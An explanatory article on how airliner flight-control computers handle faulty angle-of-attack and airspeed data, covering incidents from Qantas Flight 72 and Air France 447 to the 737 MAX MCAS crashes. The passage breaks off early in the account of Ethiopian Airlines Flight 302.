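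Simulation did not reveal the problem, because engineers had to choose which inputs to try. They tested the situation that had prompted the redesign and repeated earlier tests to check that the change had broken nothing else. Nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected the problem. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not usually look closely at a change of this kind.

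Engineers could probably have found the flaw by starting with the algorithm instead of a list of known faults and asking what every type of input would do in each mode, especially when the mode changes. The ATSB accepts that this would be very hard for a complete flight control system, but considers the effort more justifiable for a small change to a safety-critical function. Here, engineers would have asked what happens if the value is wrong at the moment the freeze ends.

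Simple software checks would also have helped, such as comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. In level flight the two are nearly equal, so an angle of attack reading of 50 degrees with the nose almost on the horizon cannot be right. But every extra check adds complexity and can introduce new errors, and in 1992 nobody had identified a need for this one.

### How rare and how dangerous the flaw was

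Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours in which bad angle-of-attack data from a single ADIRU caused a pitch-down, a rate of about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per flight hour. The certification guidance allowed up to $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous effect, so the aircraft met the standard. Airbus's own target was less than $10^{-9}$, and the observed rate was about 36 times that limit.

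By the usual statistical method for rare events, a single case in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate from about $10^{-9}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The record is therefore consistent with the aircraft having met the limit, but does not prove that it did.

The flaw's classification depends on how bad the outcome could have been. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. The elevator movement on Flight 72 was close to the largest that the stall protection and the pitch-up compensation could command together. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds, but the rejection rule removes a faulty value after one second. The compensation does not work at approach speeds. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude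 even if the pilot did nothing.

These safeguards protect the aircraft better than the people in it. Passengers move about and unfasten their belts in cruise, so a pitch-down of less than two seconds injured more than a third of those on board. The injuries could have been worse if the cabin crew had been using service carts.

### The repair and its lessons

On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident and before the ADIRU fault had been explained, Airbus told A330 crews to respond to an inertial fault by switching off both the inertial and air data halves of the affected unit (ATSB, 2011). The Flight 72 crew had had no reason to switch off the air data half. EASA made the procedure mandatory in November. Airbus revised it in January 2009, after the December event, to have crews also turn off the unit's rotary selector so that other systems would not use its data.

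The permanent fix was new software for the primary computers. They still average values 1 and 2, but the 1.2-second freeze is gone. The computers run more consistency checks on the three values and look for oscillation in each one. If a value keeps jumping, they reject that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight, even if no single jump lasts long. The aircraft then also stops giving false stall warnings based on that unit. Qantas's A330s all had an interim version by November 2009, and by the end of 2011 EASA had certified the new software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models.

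Airbus also checked how the A330 and A340 computers processed other ADIRU data and found more weaknesses in handling repeated spikes. These were minor and mattered only if another ADIRU was already out of action. The investigators advised other manufacturers not to rely on past experience and lists of known equipment failures when looking for ways a complex system could go wrong. They also called for more research into how engineers evaluate designs and whether better tools, training and guidance would help them find errors.

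## Can comparing several sensors keep bad data out?

On Flight 72, two of the three air data units sent correct angles of attack throughout. Airbus's repair made the computers compare the three values more carefully. This works if only one source is wrong, but it is much weaker if two fail together. If no sources agree, the computers may discard them all, and the crew then loses the protections that depended on them.

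### How voting works

Voting means comparing redundant sensors or computers and discarding the one that disagrees. The simplest rule uses the median, the middle value of three. If two vanes read 2.3 and 2.4 degrees and a faulty one reads 50.6, the average is 18.4 degrees but the median is 2.4. A single bad reading, however extreme, cannot move the median of three outside the range of the two good ones. With only two vanes, a computer can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. A function that reads a single vane, as MCAS did on the first 737 MAX aircraft, has no second reading to compare it with.

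Computers also need a rule for dropping a sensor that has failed. On the A320 family, the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, compare each vane's angle with the mean of all three and reject an air data unit whose angle is too far from it, according to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigator. Suppose one vane reads $b$ and the other two read the true angle $g$. The mean is $(b+2g)/3$, so the distances from it are

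$$\text{bad vane: } \tfrac{2}{3}\,|b-g| \qquad \text{good vanes: } \tfrac{1}{3}\,|b-g|$$

The bad vane is twice as far from the average as each good one, so the computers drop it. If two vanes read $b$ and only one reads $g$, the good vane is twice as far from the average as the others. The rule identifies the vane in the minority, which is the faulty one only if most of the vanes work.

| Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 | True angle | Median | Vane farthest from the mean |
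|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3° | 2.4° | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.4° | Vane 3, which is faulty |
| 4.5° | 4.5° | 2.0° | 2.0° | 4.5° | Vane 3, which is correct |
| 4.5° | 4.5° | 4.5° | 2.0° | 4.5° | None |

### When one cause disables several sensors

In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several redundant parts in the same way. Such failures matter because certification relies on multiplying small probabilities. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 33 years to fly a billion hours.

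Take a vane that gives a wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, as a round figure. If the three vanes fail independently, the chance that two of them fail in the same hour is about

$$3 \times (10^{-5})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-10}$$

which is within the limit. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that also affects a second vane. Double failures then occur at a rate of about $10^{-2} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is 100 times the limit. A fourth vane would do little to reduce that rate if the same cause could reach it too.

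Ice is the obvious cause of several vanes failing together, because they all fly through the same air, but maintenance and design can also cause it. In 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, after two of its vanes stuck at ordinary cruise angles. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the sensor bodies when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier, and it froze at altitude. When the crew slowed the aircraft to test its low-speed protection, the stuck vanes kept the protection from acting, and the aircraft stalled.

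Vanes can also stick in a way that triggers the protection. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014) describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack probes became blocked during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and stall protection activated as the Mach number rose. The FAA ordered operators to replace the probes' conical plates, the suspected cause, with flat ones.

### Lufthansa Flight 1829

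On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in rain. Eight minutes later, at about 19,500 feet and −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze. The flight recorder showed 4.2 degrees from one and 4.6 from the other, both plausible angles for a climb, and neither value changed for about an hour and a half.

By 08:03, the aircraft had reached Mach 0.675. The rising Mach number had lowered alpha prot, the protection's threshold, to 4.2 degrees, just below the 4.5-degree angle of attack that the computers were using. The captain noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed scale was rising unusually fast. The first officer reduced the rate of climb so that the aircraft could accelerate, which is a sensible response to low speed, but the acceleration raised the Mach number and lowered the threshold further.

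The first officer then disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection waits until the angle is 1 degree above alpha prot, but in manual flight it starts at alpha prot. The measured angle was already 0.3 degrees above alpha prot, so the protection activated at once and lowered the nose. The first officer pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below it. About 45 seconds after the autopilot came off, the first officer said that the aircraft was barely responding, and the captain took over with the aircraft descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain pulled the stick fully back, the nose rose, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet after losing roughly 4,000 feet.

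Full back stick raised the nose because it ordered alpha max, which was 5.8 degrees when the dive began, still above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. The computers move the elevators until the measured angle matches the one the stick orders, but a frozen vane's reading doesn't change. The nose therefore kept rising if the stick ordered more than 4.5 degrees and kept falling if it ordered less. The captain could fly level only by holding the stick about two-thirds of the way back, where the order equalled the frozen reading.

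A minute after the dive began, the computers rejected air data unit 3, which was connected to the only working vane. That vane's reading had moved away from the two frozen ones as the true angle decreased.

The crew then spent most of an hour finding the cause. They confirmed that the airspeed was right, but found no procedure for their situation in the handbook. Resetting the flight augmentation computers did not help. Because a fault message referred to vane 3, Lufthansa's technicians suggested by text message that the crew turn off air data unit 3 if necessary. The crew tried this at 08:36, but it changed nothing because the flight control computers had already stopped using that unit.

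The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 08:11. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and at 08:57 that turning off unit 2 might be enough. The crew turned it off at 08:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so only one unit remained, and the aircraft went into alternate law, which ended stall protection. The captain could stop pulling, and automatic trim and the autopilot worked again. The protection had been acting on false data for 55 minutes. The crew landed safely at their destination at 09:49.

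On 8 December, Airbus told A320-family crews how to recognise the problem and instructed them to turn off two of the three air data units if it occurred. The next day, EASA's emergency directive *AD 2014-0266-E* (2014) made the procedure mandatory and required airlines to inform their crews before their next flight. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) extended the order to US operators in January.

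Earlier in 2014, EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014) had already warned that two or three probes blocked at the same angle could activate stall protection. Airbus had also written an emergency procedure for blocked probes, but Flight 1829's crew found nothing in their handbook that fitted. The emergency directive gave crews a remedy but did not keep the vanes from freezing. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) replaced it with a directive on changing the sensors. The manufacturer found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why Flight 1829's three vanes had stuck.

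### What Air France 447 lost when the computers rejected its speeds

If the computers on Flight 1829 had switched to alternate law on their own, the crew would have been spared an hour of work, but when the computers on Air France Flight 447 did so, the crew lost protection that they turned out to need.

The A330 measures airspeed with pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. The flight control computers normally use the median of three speeds, according to the final report by BEA, France's accident investigator. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two differ too much, the computers reject them as well and switch to alternate law.

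The flight control computers also switch to alternate law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. An aircraft would have to brake at more than 1.5 g to lose speed that fast, so the reading must be wrong. Because this rule doesn't compare the probes with each other, it can catch three probes that fail together, which voting cannot.

On 1 June 2009, the A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its probes. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for 61 seconds at most.

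But the pilot flying had pulled the nose up sharply. Alternate law did not prevent that pull from stalling the aircraft, and less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected the aircraft was outside its flight envelope. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the recording ended, the aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute with its nose 16 degrees up. All 228 people on board died.

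The angle-of-attack vanes appear to have worked, since BEA found that the angle of attack had passed the warning threshold each time the stall warning started. The computers dropped stall protection because of the speed probes' readings, even though the protection uses the vanes to measure angle of attack. One reason to drop it is that the threshold depends on Mach number. At Mach 0.8 in cruise, the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, and that angle is larger at low Mach numbers. A protection that relied on an iced probe's reading of Mach 0.3 would have acted too late.

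Even a late limit might have kept the stall from getting deeper, though nobody can say how much it would have helped this crew. Airbus's newer pitch limit for alternate law provides some of the missing protection.

Another rejection rule silenced the stall warning. A vane needs enough airflow to point the right way, so if all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack values as invalid and the warning stops. In a deep stall, the measured speed can drop that low while the wing is still far beyond its critical angle. If the pilot then lowers the nose, the speed can rise back above 60 knots and restart the warning, so the correct action seems to cause the problem.

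The crew also got no message that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The flight director bars, which show pilots how to steer, vanished and came back several times, because they return as soon as two air data units and two inertial units are valid again. The computers treated units as valid when their readings agreed, so two probes that were wrong by the same amount could pass.

BEA found that the safety model relied on the crew to control the flight path first and then diagnose the fault. Surprise left the crew unable to control the flight path, and therefore unable to diagnose the fault. BEA described the model as being in "common failure mode". The failure that disconnected the autopilot also confused the pilots, whereas designers who treat pilots as a backup for the automation assume that the two fail independently.

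On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal, and fined each €225,000, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026). The presiding judge faulted the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes "within which the pilots' actions occurred", as The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court.

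### The failed sensor that a Boeing 777 started using again

The 777 has one ADIRU instead of three equal ones. It has many spare parts inside, including six accelerometers, so it can keep working after an accelerometer fails and airlines can postpone the repair. A separate secondary unit with its own sensors backs it up.

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet on autopilot after leaving Perth. The crew saw a low-airspeed message, and the speed scale then showed the aircraft close to both its stalling speed and its overspeed limit. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stick shaker went off.

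ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset to an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 began to give false high values, and the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) correctly stopped using it. The maintenance computer stored a record of the failure, but the ADIRU's software did not check that record when the unit restarted. This had no effect while the other accelerometers worked. When accelerometer 6 failed in 2005, the software excluded it and started using accelerometer 5 again.

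False accelerations affect more than stall protection. The 777's normal control law uses load factor, so a false value changes how the computers move the elevators even in the middle of the envelope. Boeing's soft limits don't prevent this, because they only determine what happens when a pilot pushes towards a limit.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle, which also received the false data, increased thrust, and the captain pulled the levers back to idle. The nose then rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. On the way back to Perth he tried both autopilots, and each time the aircraft banked right and pitched down, so he flew by hand and reported no further control problems.

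The automatic throttle kept reactivating after the captain pressed its disconnect switches, because these leave it armed and it turns back on if it detects low speed for one second. At 3,000 feet on the approach, it added thrust again because of another false low speed. To keep it off, the crew would have had to turn off its arming switches on a different panel.

A safeguard that had seemed unnecessary kept the upset from being worse. The 777's flight computers compared the ADIRU's accelerations with those from the secondary unit and took the middle value, which limits the effect of a bad one. Tests during development had indicated that the ADIRU could never send such bad values, but Boeing kept the comparison. After the upset, Boeing told airlines not to dispatch a 777 whose secondary unit was out of service.

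Engineers tested the software against its specification, but no test included the sequence of a failure with high output values, a restart and a second failure that exposed the fault. The failure on Flight 72 also required a particular order of events that nobody had thought to test. Crews of the 777 had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because Boeing expected the ADIRU's redundancy to prevent it.

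Redundancy also hid the original failure, an effect engineers call failure masking. The ADIRU had logged an internal fault, but the airline did not have to replace the unit until a second failure produced a message in the cockpit. Boeing told the investigators that operators decided whether to replace it earlier "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper in NASA's archive, uses this upset as an example.

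On 29 August 2005, the FAA ordered all 777 operators to install an old version of the ADIRU software in which other functions had suppressed the error. A corrected version followed in November. Boeing later added an unreliable-airspeed checklist and guidance in its training manual on disconnecting the primary flight computers, using a switch the 777 had always had.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

Comparing sensors cannot help if a computer corrupts a good value after receiving it. That may have happened on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the NTSB's account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports.

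The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch-down after 4 to 5 seconds. The pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The A320 has two ELACs, and one takes over if the other fails. JetBlue reported a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and replaced the computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

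On 28 November, Airbus told operators that ELACs of one hardware type, running software version L104, were vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the structure. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. For many aircraft, the fix was to return to the previous software version. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

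Space weather specialists doubt that the Sun was involved. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, a cause investigators also considered after Flight 72. Such particles come from solar eruptions and, as cosmic rays, from outside the solar system. No solar proton storm was in progress on 30 October, so a cosmic ray is the more plausible source, according to *Single Event Upset*, a note from SIDC, the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity. A strong solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitudes on 11 November, 12 days after the incident.

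The evidence for a particle strike is indirect. Airbus tested the possible causes in a simulator that includes real aircraft computers and ruled out everything except radiation. A flipped bit leaves no mark on the chip, so investigators may never find direct proof. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the ELACs. They claim that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault that occurs when one ELAC takes over from the other, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be true, because a corrupted value could have moved the elevators and then caused the switchover.

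The NTSB's preliminary report, published in January 2026, describes the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was still open in late August. Investigators examined the ELACs at Thales in France and sent other components to their makers. They later brought in Northrop Grumman's German subsidiary LITEF as a technical adviser.

### Checking a vane against other instruments

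Synthetic air data is an estimate of speed or angle of attack calculated from other measurements. Because it uses different instruments, the ice or water that blocks two vanes need not affect it. In wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack is the difference between the pitch angle $\theta$ and the angle of the flight path $\gamma$:

$$\alpha \approx \theta - \gamma, \qquad \sin\gamma = \frac{\text{vertical speed}}{\text{true airspeed}}$$

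On Flight 1829, comparing the vane readings with an angle of attack calculated from other measurements could have exposed the error. When the captain took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. At a true airspeed of about 420 knots, the flight path was about 5.4 degrees below the horizon. The angle of attack was therefore about 2 degrees, but the frozen vanes showed 4.5.

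The estimate would have been much less useful a minute earlier, when the protection started. The nose was then 4.5 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing at about 500 feet a minute, which gives an angle of attack of a little under 4 degrees, only about half a degree from the frozen value. A computer that treated every half-degree difference as a failure would often reject good vanes, because vertical air movement disturbs the estimate. Air rising at 5 knots changes the true angle by 0.7 degrees at 400 knots and by 2 degrees at an approach speed of 140 knots, a change that a vane measures but the formula leaves out. The estimate is therefore least reliable in gusts near the ground, where an error is most dangerous.

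The lift equation provides another check. If the computers know the aircraft's weight, load factor and speed, they can calculate the wing's angle of attack. They can also calculate the speed from the angle of attack measured by the vanes. By BEA's figures, an error of 1 degree in angle of attack changes the calculated speed by about 25 knots in cruise and 5 knots on approach. That is too coarse for routine flying in cruise but good enough to reveal a blocked probe, since pitot icing makes the indicated speed drop from 272 to 97 knots in BEA's example of an A330 at 35,000 feet.

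The same example shows how one bad probe can cause errors in several readings. The computers use the pitot pressure to calculate Mach number, which they use to correct altitude and outside temperature. In BEA's example, the indicated altitude falls by about 300 feet and the indicated temperature rises by 23 degrees, though neither has actually changed. The displayed vertical speed also jumps briefly, so an estimate of angle of attack that used it would not be independent of the probe. A computer also cannot use the vanes to check the speed and that speed to check the vanes, because an error in either would affect both.

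Inertial data avoids this problem. The A330 in the example is flying at 461 knots through the air into a 30-knot headwind, so its speed over the ground is 431 knots. When the probe ices up, the calculated airspeed drops to 182 knots, but the inertial units still measure 431 knots over the ground. The computers then calculate a tailwind of 249 knots. The wind can't change by almost 280 knots in a few seconds, so the airspeed must be wrong, even if all three probes agree.

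After detecting an error, the computers still have to decide what to do next. On Flight 1829, a check that tolerated differences of up to 2 degrees would not have prevented the nose from dropping, but it could have ended the false protection after about 45 seconds instead of 55 minutes. The aircraft would then have been in alternate law, with the crew pulling hard on the stick and no firm limit to prevent a stall.

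## What did MCAS do on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed?

MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane on each flight. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, that vane gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down until the crew lost control. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

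### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete. Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737 instead, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits close to the ground. The previous generation's engines had 17 inches of ground clearance, compared with 29 inches on the 757, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher up.

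At a high angle of attack, the large engine casings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which helps raise the nose. Boeing's pilots noticed the effect in a wind-up turn, a high-speed test manoeuvre in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn. As they pulled back on the control column, it resisted less. US rules require a smooth response in this manoeuvre, because a pilot who feels the column getting lighter can easily pull too far.

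Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot has to pull harder to hold the same angle. Using the earlier approximation that one degree of elevator has the same effect as half a degree of stabilizer, it takes 1.2 degrees of elevator to balance 0.6 degrees of nose-down stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, noted that this was a new use of the stabilizer, which normally relieves force on the column rather than adding it.

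### How the limit grew from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, which rarely happens on an airline flight. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

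The stabilizer needed the larger angle at low speed because the force on the tail falls with the square of the speed. At half the speed, it has to move four times as far for the same effect, or 2.4 degrees instead of 0.6. But an aircraft that has just taken off may be flying well above its stalling speed, and at 300 knots each degree of stabilizer has four times the effect it has at 150 knots.

For MCAS to work at low speed, Boeing also had to remove the load factor condition, since an aircraft can slow into a stall at only 1 g. That condition had protected against a faulty vane. An aircraft climbing normally after take-off flies at about 1 g, so a false angle of attack reading alone would not have triggered the original design.

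Boeing's engineers raised both weaknesses that later mattered. In December 2015, one asked whether a single failed vane could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept cancelling his trim inputs, and the engineer who had asked about the vane wanted this examined. A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety issue, although a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

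Another engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down at once if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. That can be true only of faults the computers detect, and they can't detect a steady, plausible but wrong value from one vane unless something compares it with the other vane's value. At a review that month, the participants decided no redesign was needed.

### What one activation did

On any one flight, MCAS used the angle-of-attack vane on only one side of the nose. It activated when that vane showed a high angle of attack, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It then trimmed the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.

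The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. With the flaps up, however, these move the stabilizer at only about 0.2 degrees a second. A pilot who trims for $t$ seconds after MCAS has run for $s$ seconds changes the stabilizer, in the nose-up direction, by

$$\Delta i = 0.2\,t - 0.27\,s$$

The pilot has to trim for 1.35 seconds to undo each second of MCAS trim, so undoing a full activation takes 12.5 seconds.

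Releasing the switch also reset MCAS. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again, according to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not the total. A pilot who corrected too little each time could end up with the stabilizer at its nose-down stop. Two full activations without correction would move the stabilizer 5 degrees, which by the same round figure would take 10 degrees of elevator to balance. When investigators tried this in a MAX simulator, the column became too heavy to move.

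Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Vanes used | At least two | One |
| Activations | One | Repeated after each pilot trim input, while the reading stayed high |
| Nose-down authority | Small enough to counter easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
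| Pulling the column back | Stops it | Does not stop it |

### Why pulling back did not stop it

On earlier 737s, switches connected to the control column cut the electric trim when the pilot moves the column in the opposite direction. If the stabilizer starts running nose-down by itself, the pilot's instinctive pull on the column stops it. MCAS had to bypass this safeguard because it was meant to make the column heavier as the pilot pulled towards a stall, and it couldn't do that if pulling switched it off.

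Boeing could have kept some of the safeguard by letting a very hard pull on the control column stop MCAS, or by limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total, but it did neither. Boeing reasoned that the crew could counter a false activation with the elevator alone, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings, as reproduced by the trade site AirInsight.

To stop MCAS permanently, the crew had to use two cutout switches on the centre pedestal. On the previous generation of 737, one of these switches disabled only the automatic trim, so the pilots could still use electric trim. On the MAX, either switch disabled both kinds of trim, so a crew that shut off MCAS had to move the stabilizer by hand with a wheel beside each pilot's knee.

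### The vane that read 21 degrees too high

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old when its left vane began to malfunction. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigator, traces the fault through four days of repairs. On 26 October, warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. The flags returned on later flights. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and cleared the fault messages, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the vane's sensor.

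The old sensor had a break in its wiring that opened whenever it was colder than about 60°C. The replacement had been on another airline's 737, and Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had overhauled it in 2017. It left the shop with a bias of 21 degrees. The computers had rejected the old sensor's signal as invalid and withheld the speed and altitude readings that depended on it, but they accepted the new sensor's signal, which was wrong by a constant amount.

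A correct installation test would have exposed the bias. The special test fixture was not available in Denpasar, so the engineer used an alternative method, which is to move the vane to three positions and check the reading at each. He did not record the readings. He gave investigators photographs of the test, but KNKT established that some of them showed a different aircraft.

The MAX also had an alert meant to warn crews when the two vanes disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air's aircraft did not have.

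### The crew that landed safely

The aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta that evening. As it took off, the stick shaker started on the captain's column and continued for the whole flight. The captain compared the two speed displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his was wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began trimming nose-down. The captain noticed that the trim moved each time the first officer stopped correcting it. After three activations, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold, and the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the movement returned, so he turned it off again. The first officer trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

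These pilots had no more information about MCAS than the next crew. But an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them, and the captain had handed over the flying early, which left him free to watch the trim. He recognised that the stabilizer was moving without a command, an old problem that 737 pilots train for, and the crew could respond without knowing the cause.

The crew then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still running. None of the three checklists they had used called for landing at the nearest airport. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the column's feel system. He did not mention the stick shaker, the nose-down trim or the cutout switches. The aircraft should have been grounded, according to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019).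 Instead, an engineer flushed the left air pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the systems passed, and released the aircraft at 02:30.

### Lion Air Flight 610

Four hours later, the aircraft took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started on the captain's side as the nose wheel left the ground. The computers use angle of attack to correct the measured speed and altitude, so the false reading made both wrong. Shortly after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173. Half a minute later, the displays showed altitudes of 340 and 570 feet. The false reading triggered alerts about speed, altitude and column feel, but the crew got no alert about angle of attack.

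At 06:21:37 the captain, who was flying, asked the first officer to carry out the memorised first steps of the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond, and later said he could not find the checklist. He began reading it 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's request.

At 06:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS acted for the first time. In about ten seconds it moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. On the 737's trim scale, one unit is one degree, lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and zero is near the end of the stabilizer's travel. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS stopped because it works only with the flaps up, but KNKT's chronology contains no sign that either pilot knew why.

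The flaps stayed out for the next two and a half minutes while the aircraft climbed to about 5,000 feet. At 06:25:13, the flaps started to retract again. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the change.

MCAS resumed at 06:25:27 and acted 21 times before the captain gave up control. Each time, he trimmed the nose back up. The times in KNKT's chronology add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down movement by MCAS and about 122 seconds of nose-up trim by the captain. He needed 1.35 seconds of trim to cancel each second of MCAS but averaged 1.27, so the stabilizer moved nose-down from about 6.2 units to 4.8. He still kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet for more than five minutes.

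During those minutes, the first officer read through the airspeed checklist, which had nothing to do with the stabilizer. He also answered the controllers, who gave the crew seven new headings after the flaps came up for the first time. Neither pilot moved the cutout switches. At 06:28:18 the captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an airline engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control and began talking to the controllers. The chronology does not record the captain mentioning how often he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed for three seconds, which brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units. After that, his corrections were much shorter than the captain's had been.

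| MCAS started | MCAS ran for | First officer trimmed for | Lowest stabilizer position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s, in two inputs | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | | | |

In these four complete activations, MCAS ran for 23 seconds. The first officer needed 31 seconds of trim to undo that but trimmed for only 10. He pulled harder on the column, but the stabilizer overpowered the elevators. At 06:31:33 he told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging with the controller to keep other traffic clear, replied that it was OK. The first officer was still pulling when the descent rate passed 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording ended at 06:31:54.

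The captain's technique would have kept the aircraft in the air for longer, and extending the flaps again would have stopped MCAS altogether. Both pilots could also reach the switches that the previous crew had used to save their flight. But the design left little room for error. The first officer lost the aircraft within a minute of taking over, after pressing a trim switch too briefly.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

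Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 08:38 local time with 157 people on board. Seconds after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane showed about 15. The stick shaker started on the captain's side, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain tried to engage the autopilot, which disconnected at first and then stayed engaged for about half a minute. The automatic throttle stayed on, and the engines remained at take-off thrust.

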